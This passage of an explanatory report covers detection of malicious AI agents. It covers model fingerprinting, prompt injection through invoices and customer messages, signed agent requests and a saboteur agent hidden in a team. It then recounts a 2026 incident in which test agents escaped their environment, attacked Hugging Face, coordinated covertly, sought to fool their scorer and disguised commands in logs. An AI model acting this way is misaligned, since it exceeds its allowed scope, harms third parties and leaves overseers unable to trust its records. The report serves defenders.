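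The harness tests correctly identified the harness in 92% of attacks (66 of 72, inferred from the published percentages). Three of the six failures were short sessions with too little evidence, and in the other three the model's own behaviour caused the error. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 72 attacks, so always answering "Claude Code" would have been right 37.5% of the time, which is a fairer baseline than 25%. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so some of the behaviour attributed to the harness could be the model's.

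The test results may also be too high because the researchers used five of the 15 tested models while improving each decoy. They held back goals and harnesses but not models, so the results could be lower for a model that played no part in the design.

### Trace and the evidence from commands

A decoy that requires a written risk assessment works only if the agent writes one. Trace, presented by Ediga and Chattopadhyay in 2026, identifies an agent's model family from the shell commands the agent types after breaking into a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Trace was correct in 98% of sessions.

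Trace's figure is higher than Shibboleth's, but its task was easier. Trace had to choose among seven models, each from a different family, so random guessing would have been right about 14% of the time. All the sessions came from a single scenario similar to a hacking exercise, and the test sessions resembled the training sessions. Shibboleth had to separate close relatives, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on goals and harnesses that its writing templates didn't include. Nobody has published results for both systems on the same attacks.

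Commands have an advantage as evidence because an intruder has to type them even when instructed to conceal the model's name. Shibboleth's SSH decoy already records them, but its developers haven't yet used them for identification. Neither system would help much if the intruder only used Dorota's password to read her mail, because he wouldn't need to type a shell command or apply for a set of keys.

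### Browsing agents on ordinary websites

Other researchers have studied agents that shop, search or fill in forms on websites. Their work is relevant because a fraudster's agent may use an ordinary browser, for instance to open Dorota's webmail. But the agents they studied were doing harmless tasks, and the studies identify different things.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model behind an agent. They had 14 models look up answers on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, all in the same harness, while a script in the page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing. The widely quoted result of 96% is the F1 for the model that was easiest to identify, on one set of tasks. The lowest score for any model was 45%, and the average over all four sets was about 75%. The average was 27% after 10 recorded events and 72% after 100, so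 the classifier needed a fairly long visit to work well.

Timing was the most useful signal, so random pauses between actions made the classifier much less accurate. Retraining it on visits with such pauses largely restored its accuracy, because it came to rely more on where the agents clicked and which actions they chose. Changing the harness reduced accuracy more than the pauses did. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, but training on both brought the average back to between 74% and 81%.

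Shibboleth's writing classifier, by contrast, lost at most four percentage points on an unfamiliar harness, probably because the model writes the text itself, while the harness affects how quickly a click follows a decision and what the model can see of the page. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* notes that the models in coding agents may also behave differently in different harnesses, and that a service may switch between models during one task.

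Three other studies identify the agent software and not the model inside it:

| Study | What it compared | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?* | Six agents, people and traditional web crawlers | 100% accuracy from network traffic, browser details and behaviour together |
| Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* | Six agents, people and simpler bots | Network and browser details distinguished every agent |
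| *FP-Agent* (2026) | Seven agents and people | Typing, scrolling and mouse movements were distinctive; browser details told agents apart less well when several shared them |

The classifier got its perfect score on a test site that the researchers built, with five small tasks designed to bring out differences between the agents. Three of the six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the classifier still told them apart, which confirms that it was recognising the software. After only three requests from a visitor, its F1 was just over 60%.

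Fayolle and colleagues found that settings meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect. A program that identifies itself as an ordinary browser but connects in a way that browser never does stands out more than one that doesn't identify itself as a browser.

An attacking agent may not use a browser. In the one Shibboleth session whose records Pasquini and colleagues print at length, every request came from curl, a command-line program for fetching web addresses. Curl doesn't run a page's scripts, so a script that tracks clicks and mouse movements would have recorded nothing.

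Attackers can also use these methods. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious website could identify the model behind a visitor's assistant and show it a prompt injection known to work on that model, while showing other visitors a harmless page.

### When the model is unknown

New models appear every few weeks, so a defender's collection of fingerprints is always somewhat out of date. The names agents declare are then the most useful evidence because they don't depend on the collection. An early trial of Shibboleth on the internet recorded an attack by an agent that identified itself as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness and had no independent record to confirm the identification, so it is plausible but unverified.

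The writing classifier always picks the closest template, so it labels an unknown model as the known model it most resembles. A defender could set a minimum similarity and label anything below it as unknown, but Pasquini and colleagues don't test such a limit. The harness tests are less restricted, because a result that fits none of the four harnesses in the experiment can still point to another whose code the researchers had read.

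Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how hard it is to detect an unfamiliar model. They left each model out of the training data in turn and tested whether its visits could be distinguished from those of the 13 others. For most models the AUC was above 0.60, where 0.50 is chance, and the highest was 0.84 for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was included in training. When it was left out, the AUC was as low as 0.38, which means the classifier tended to score its visits as more familiar than those of the models in the training data.

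A defender can quickly add a new model to Shibboleth by running a few simulated attacks with it and storing the average of the resulting texts, without retraining. But he has to know that the model exists and be able to run it, which he couldn't do with a model that an attacker had modified privately. The decoys also become less useful with use. Pasquini and colleagues have published their code, so attackers can study it, and the researchers expect to keep generating new decoys as old ones become known.

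### What a fingerprint doesn't identify

Even a correct fingerprint does little to identify who was behind an attack. The operator in the Unit 42 case had four harnesses installed and could have left a different fingerprint with each victim. The confirmed break-ins were manual, so an agent's fingerprint wouldn't have connected them to the failed automated attempts. Unit 42 traced the operator to the Chinese city of Zhuhai mainly through activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and OpenAI used its own account records to find and disable an account it believes was involved.

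Two break-ins that involve the same model and harness may still have different operators, because thousands of people may use that combination. Suppose that one in every 100 pairs of break-ins has the same operator, so the odds are 1 to 99, and that each operator always uses the same tools. If 20% of all attacks use a certain model and harness, finding that combination in both break-ins multiplies the odds by five, to about 1 to 20, so they still probably have different operators. If only one attack in 1,000 uses the combination, the match multiplies the odds by 1,000, to about 10 to 1. Identification errors would weaken both results, especially the second, because a rare combination may be identified by mistake more often than it is actually used.

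A fingerprint also doesn't show whether an attack was authorized. The agents in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments stole keys and copied data with their owners' approval, on machines set up for the tests.

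## Telling a malicious agent from a legitimate one

As long as Dorota's employer has no agents of its own, any automated session in her mailbox is suspicious. Once the firm uses agents to pay invoices and answer customers, and hires a security tester who works with one, most of the agents in its records have permission to be there. Recognising an agent, or even fingerprinting its model, then does little to show whether it belongs to an attacker.

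TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Exabeam, cites a forecast that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025.

### Why the old warning signs weaken

Security software often looks for stolen accounts by comparing a user's activity with a baseline of what that user normally does. This works for people because they keep fairly regular hours, use the same applications and sign in from familiar places. An agent may work all night and call dozens of services within seconds as part of one ordinary task. The TechRadar article therefore argues that the firm should check whether activity is unusual for that particular agent rather than for a person.

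The likelihood ratio from the earlier arithmetic measures how much value a warning sign loses when legitimate agents also show it. Suppose 30% of malicious sessions and 1% of harmless ones at Dorota's firm happen at night. A night session then multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. If the firm starts running agents overnight and 25% of harmless sessions now happen at night, a night session multiplies the odds by only 1.2. High speed and heavy tool use lose value in the same way.

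These signs still work for an account that only a person uses. A 3 am sign-in to Dorota's account remains odd, unless her assistant agent also signs in with her password. The account's baseline then mixes her habits with the agent's, so a much wider range of behaviour looks normal and a thief is harder to detect. The firm can avoid this by giving each agent its own account.

### Scope, habits and neighbouring steps

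An agent's scope is the set of systems, data and actions that its owner permits. Brian Golumbeck of the security company Optiv said in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that a firm should stop an agent that tries to leave its scope, or have somebody decide whether to allow the action. This check needs no statistics, because an action is either within the scope or outside it. But somebody has to define the scope narrowly enough for the check to be useful, because an agent with permission to read every file can steal them all without leaving its scope.

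A baseline of an agent's normal behaviour can catch some malicious activity that a broad scope permits. It records which applications the agent usually opens, which data it reads or changes, and what level of privilege it uses. But a new agent has no baseline, and an existing agent's behaviour can change suddenly when its model or instructions change. Agents also choose how to carry out a task, so two harmless runs of the same task may look different. The TechRadar article acknowledges that baselines for agents can change at any point, and that most organisations don't yet know what normal behaviour is for their agents.

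For further evidence, Jon Baker of AttackIQ, a company that tests security defences, advised IT Brew's readers to examine what happened before and after an attempted access. He recommends concentrating on steps such as gaining more privileges or moving to another machine, which an intruder needs before doing anything else. Baker also warned that an outside attacker's agent may behave much like a company's own agent trying to exceed its limits.

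All this advice comes from people who work for security companies, and none of them gives an error rate. Measurements of Yu and colleagues' fraud-style detector provide some support for using earlier steps, but only on attacks that the researchers had generated from templates.

### One query, two agents

Dorota's firm has a payment agent, which pays approved invoices every night, and a delivery agent, which tells customers where their goods are. One night both of them send the firm's database the same query:

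`SELECT name, iban FROM suppliers;`

It asks for the name and bank account number of every supplier.

| | Payment agent | Delivery agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted scope | Suppliers and invoices | Lorry positions and customer orders |
| Nights with this query, out of the last 90 | 88 | 0 |
| Step before | Reads the invoices approved for payment | Reads a customer's message |
| Step after | Sends a payment file to the firm's bank | Sends data to an unfamiliar web address |

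A monitor can assess the query much better if it knows which agent sent it, because from the query alone it would have to treat both agents alike. The payment agent runs the query on almost every harmless night and would probably also run it if hijacked, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the query is almost no evidence of an attack.

For the delivery agent, suppose the query occurs in 20% of hijacked sessions and in one harmless session in 10,000, perhaps because someone misconfigured the agent. The query is then 2,000 times as common in hijacked sessions, so seeing it raises the odds of an attack from 1:100,000 to 1:50. An attack is still unlikely. Suppose the agent also sends data to an unfamiliar address and that, among sessions that have run the query, this is 500 times as common in hijacked sessions as in harmless ones. The odds of an attack rise to 10:1, and the likely cause is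 a prompt injection in the customer's message.

The firm could also have the database enforce each agent's scope. The database would then refuse the delivery agent's query, which would protect the data and give the firm a record of the attempt.

That rule wouldn't protect the firm from the payment agent. A fraudster could make the agent pay a different account by hiding an instruction in a supplier's invoice. The agent would run its usual query at its usual hour and send a file to the usual bank, and only the account number in the file would be wrong. To catch this, the firm would have to compare the account numbers in the file with the ones it had approved.

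Now suppose the hired tester planted the customer's message. The database log would be the same as in a real attack, because his permission is in a contract that lists which systems he may attack and when. The security team should ask him whether he caused that query. If the team assumes he did, it may dismiss a real intruder who is active in the same week.

### Identifiers, signed requests and activity logs

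A firm can look up the scope of its own agents, but not the scope of someone else's agent visiting its website. Chan and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) discusses measures that could help, including agent identifiers and activity logs. With an identifier, the website can see which agent is visiting and, ideally, which company or person is responsible for it.

A name alone is easy to fake, as with the mailbox scripts that posed as Outlook. Cryptographic signatures make impersonation harder, and Web Bot Auth is an effort to standardise them for automated visitors to websites. It works roughly like this:

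1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of that request, such as the website's name and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed the signed parts or used a different private key.

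The expiry time restricts how long a thief could reuse a copied request. A successful check shows that the sender had the operator's private key, but not what the operator's customer had asked the agent to do.

A missing signature is weak evidence of malice while few harmless agents sign their requests. Suppose 95% of malicious agents and 80% of harmless ones don't sign. A missing signature then multiplies the odds of malice by about 1.2. If 90% of harmless agents eventually sign, that factor rises to 9.5. Even then, a website that refused every unsigned request would turn away the 10% of harmless agents that don't sign.

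A valid signature doesn't prove good conduct either. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. He can also steal an honest operator's key, as happened with the AI key in Anthropic's GTG-50014 case. And if a prompt injection hijacks the delivery agent at Dorota's firm, the agent's software will keep signing its requests.

Signatures are more useful for linking visits and responding to incidents. A website can tell that two visits came from the same operator, complain to that operator and refuse requests signed with its key. If the operator keeps an activity log, it can look up who gave the instructions and what else the agent did. Such logs would help connect the attacked firm's records with the operator's. They would also contain much private information about honest users, so the operator would have to decide who may read them and how long to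 keep them.

### Finding a bad participant in a group

An agent with a valid identity and a permitted role can still work against the people or agents around it. Researchers have tested whether they can detect such an agent from the record of its group's interactions alone.

*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) used records of a trivia game played by 25 teams, each made up of three people and an AI assistant. Each team played 25 rounds. The assistant gave helpful advice for the first 10 rounds to win the players' trust, then tried to make the team fail in the other 15. It was a program that had learned its strategy through reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, and was not an LLM.

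The researchers gave an LLM the chat messages, each participant's answers and how much the players trusted one another. The LLM had to decide whether the assistant was helpful or adversarial in a given stretch of the game. The assistant was adversarial in half of the five-round and ten-round stretches, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, ten rounds | Accuracy, five rounds |
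|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.4% | 50.0%, or 82.6% after extra training |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |

The more capable models did about as well with five rounds as with ten. GPT-4.1 mini's five-round results aren't directly comparable with its ten-round result because they come from a version that didn't reason before answering. With a single round, every model without extra training classified every sample as harmless. Musaffar and colleagues describe this as a bias towards "benign" that is stronger in smaller models and with shorter records.

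After extra training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1 mini caught every adversarial round, but its false positive rate was high. The paper prints the rate as 0.178, presumably meaning 17.8%. If the errors were independent, the model would wrongly flag at least one of 10 harmless rounds about 86% of the time. The researchers therefore counted flagged rounds and called the assistant malicious only when the count passed a threshold. The best threshold was three, which gave an accuracy of about 78%.

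These results are less certain than they look. The paper gives a range of 80.4% to 83.6% for o3's ten-round accuracy, but with only 50 ten-round samples, a range that allowed for the choice of samples would be about 71% to 93%. In addition, all the helpful samples came from early in a game and all the adversarial ones from later, so a trained detector could partly have learned to recognise the stage of the game.

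The paper also contradicts itself about whether the LLM had the correct trivia answers. It lists the correct answer among the data in each record, but later states that the LLM never had access to it. This matters because, with the correct answers, the LLM could simply have detected that the assistant's advice had become worse.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied groups made up entirely of LLM agents that work together on tasks such as mathematics and programming. One agent has hidden instructions to spoil the work without giving itself away. The researchers tested four ways of doing this:

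| Attack | What the hidden agent does | How it appears to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | Keeps arguing for a workable but inferior solution | Cautious |
| Reframing misalignment | Steers the group towards a related question nobody asked | Interested in the wider problem |
| Fake injection | Presents false information as an accepted standard | Knowledgeable |
| Execution delay | Demands needless detail and checks | Thorough |

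Testing only the group's final answer could miss the last attack, since the answer may be correct. The damage is the extra time and computing cost, which a company that charges by usage might have a reason to increase.

Xie and colleagues' detector, AgentXposed, follows each agent's behaviour and also questions it. It draws the questions from HEXACO, a model of human personality, and the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. When it flags an agent, the user can steer the agent back to its task or remove it from the group. The researchers report high accuracy against their four attacks and two earlier ones.

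The questioning may not work as well elsewhere. Critics of the Reid technique have long argued that it produces false confessions in people, and it isn't clear that a human personality test measures anything stable in an LLM. An attacker who knew about the questionnaire could also include suitable answers in the hidden instructions. Dorota's firm could question its own agents, but it doesn't have the same access to an intruder's agents.

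A malicious agent that delays execution may also leave the same record as an honest agent that is too careful. In the experiment, the two differ only in an instruction that the detector can't read.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had disabled some of their safeguards for the test. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to begin the attack.

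Hugging Face knew none of this when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It could tell from the thousands of automated actions that an agent system was responsible, and it thought the harness resembled one for security research, but it didn't know which model was involved. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, then stole credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend.

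Hugging Face uses an LLM to separate important security alerts from the daily noise, and it says that combining several signals exposed the break-in. The company doesn't give the time of the first alert, but it writes that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July or shortly afterwards, when the attack was ending or already over. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a warning may have gone unanswered over the weekend.

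Some of the agents' traffic looked legitimate, whether or not they meant it to. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they left commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The hijacked machines fetched the commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place. Those machines were there to process Hugging Face datasets, so the destination alone would not have looked strange. The agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

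The attack also showed more conventional signs, such as the theft of credentials. Elastic, a security software company, has matched each stage of the attack to detection rules it already offered. It did this after the attackers' methods were known, so the exercise doesn't show how soon the rules would have raised an alarm or how many false alarms they would have caused.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had LLM agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents took hours instead of the usual days to put the events in order, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay, groups 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July into about 6,280 clusters. It begins earlier than OpenAI's account because it includes what the attacking agents did in another company's test environment,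 from which they launched the attack.

Hugging Face's own logs were not enough for this. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security company, explains that investigators also recovered the agents' logs from that outside environment. The company found two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files, and it retrieved 510 of the 544 items. The retrieved items covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

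Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial AI models, which refused to analyse the attack commands. The company complained that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do have programmes that give security professionals wider access. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines, which also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

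### How two investigations met

OpenAI had received warnings about its agents before the attack, and it was still investigating a separate alarm when it discovered the connection.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents in an ExploitGym test; they let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software server, and take it offline | |
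| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | | The agents take over machines and copy data |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads to another ExploitGym test | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact the company | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of those credentials |

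Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI's investigators knew about. Each company had held half of the evidence for days, and these details linked their investigations without anyone having to fingerprint the model.

The alert of 27 June shows how knowing an agent's identity can mislead. The staff correctly traced the activity to OpenAI's own agents, which had been assigned to exploit software, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. But the agents were already using an internal server in ways their assignment didn't cover.

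Valid credentials were just as misleading, because a system that checked only whether a token was genuine would have let the agents in every time. The agents used real users' access tokens, and they connected an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network with the company's own credentials. At OpenAI, they obtained the key that an internal server used to sign administrator tokens and used it to make new tokens that the server accepted.

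For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

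Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report, though METR states that every important removal is marked in the report. The investigators relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of the material.

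METR also found that activity logs can be unreliable, because the agents had developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained at least one such substitution, all small in scale. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI's systems recorded the real commands elsewhere. Either way, an organisation investigating an agent would be wise to compare the agent's transcript with records from the machines it used.

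### What "malicious" means to a detector

If "malicious" describes a person's intent, the attack on Hugging Face was not malicious. OpenAI calls its models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. But Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and report a break-in to the police. It would presumably have wanted its monitoring software to flag the agents even though no criminal had sent them.

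Telemetry doesn't show intentions, so it is more practical for the owner of an attacked system to ask whether they permitted the access. By that standard, the fraudster's agent in Dorota's mailbox and OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are both cases to catch, and the hired tester's agent isn't.

The choice of definition affects a detector's measured performance. Suppose fraudsters set off six of 10 alarms, authorised testers three and a runaway agent one. Six alarms are correct if only people with bad intentions count as malicious, and seven if any access without permission counts. The firm may also value the testers' three alarms, since it hired them partly to check whether their activity would be detected.

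The company that runs the agents has more evidence, because it can read their reasoning. METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway. A monitor given the assigned scope could have checked for this. OpenAI later ran its auto-review system on records from the incident. The system uses a second model to check risky tool calls. OpenAI reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested, but gives no false positive rate.

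OpenAI also reports that its ordinary safeguards against hacking would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym. But the agents' assignment was to exploit software, so a classifier that flags exploitation would have flagged the authorised work along with the attack.

The legal test is different again, because it depends on what a person intended. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the case with the Morris worm. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that he said was an experiment, and it disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to enter the computers without permission, even if he hadn't intended the damage. According to OpenAI, nobody at the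 company intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Intention matters more once a firm has contained an attack and has to decide whom to contact. OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym tests shortly after it began investigating the alert of 19 July, and worked with Hugging Face on the investigation. Dorota's firm can't expect a fraudster to cooperate like this.
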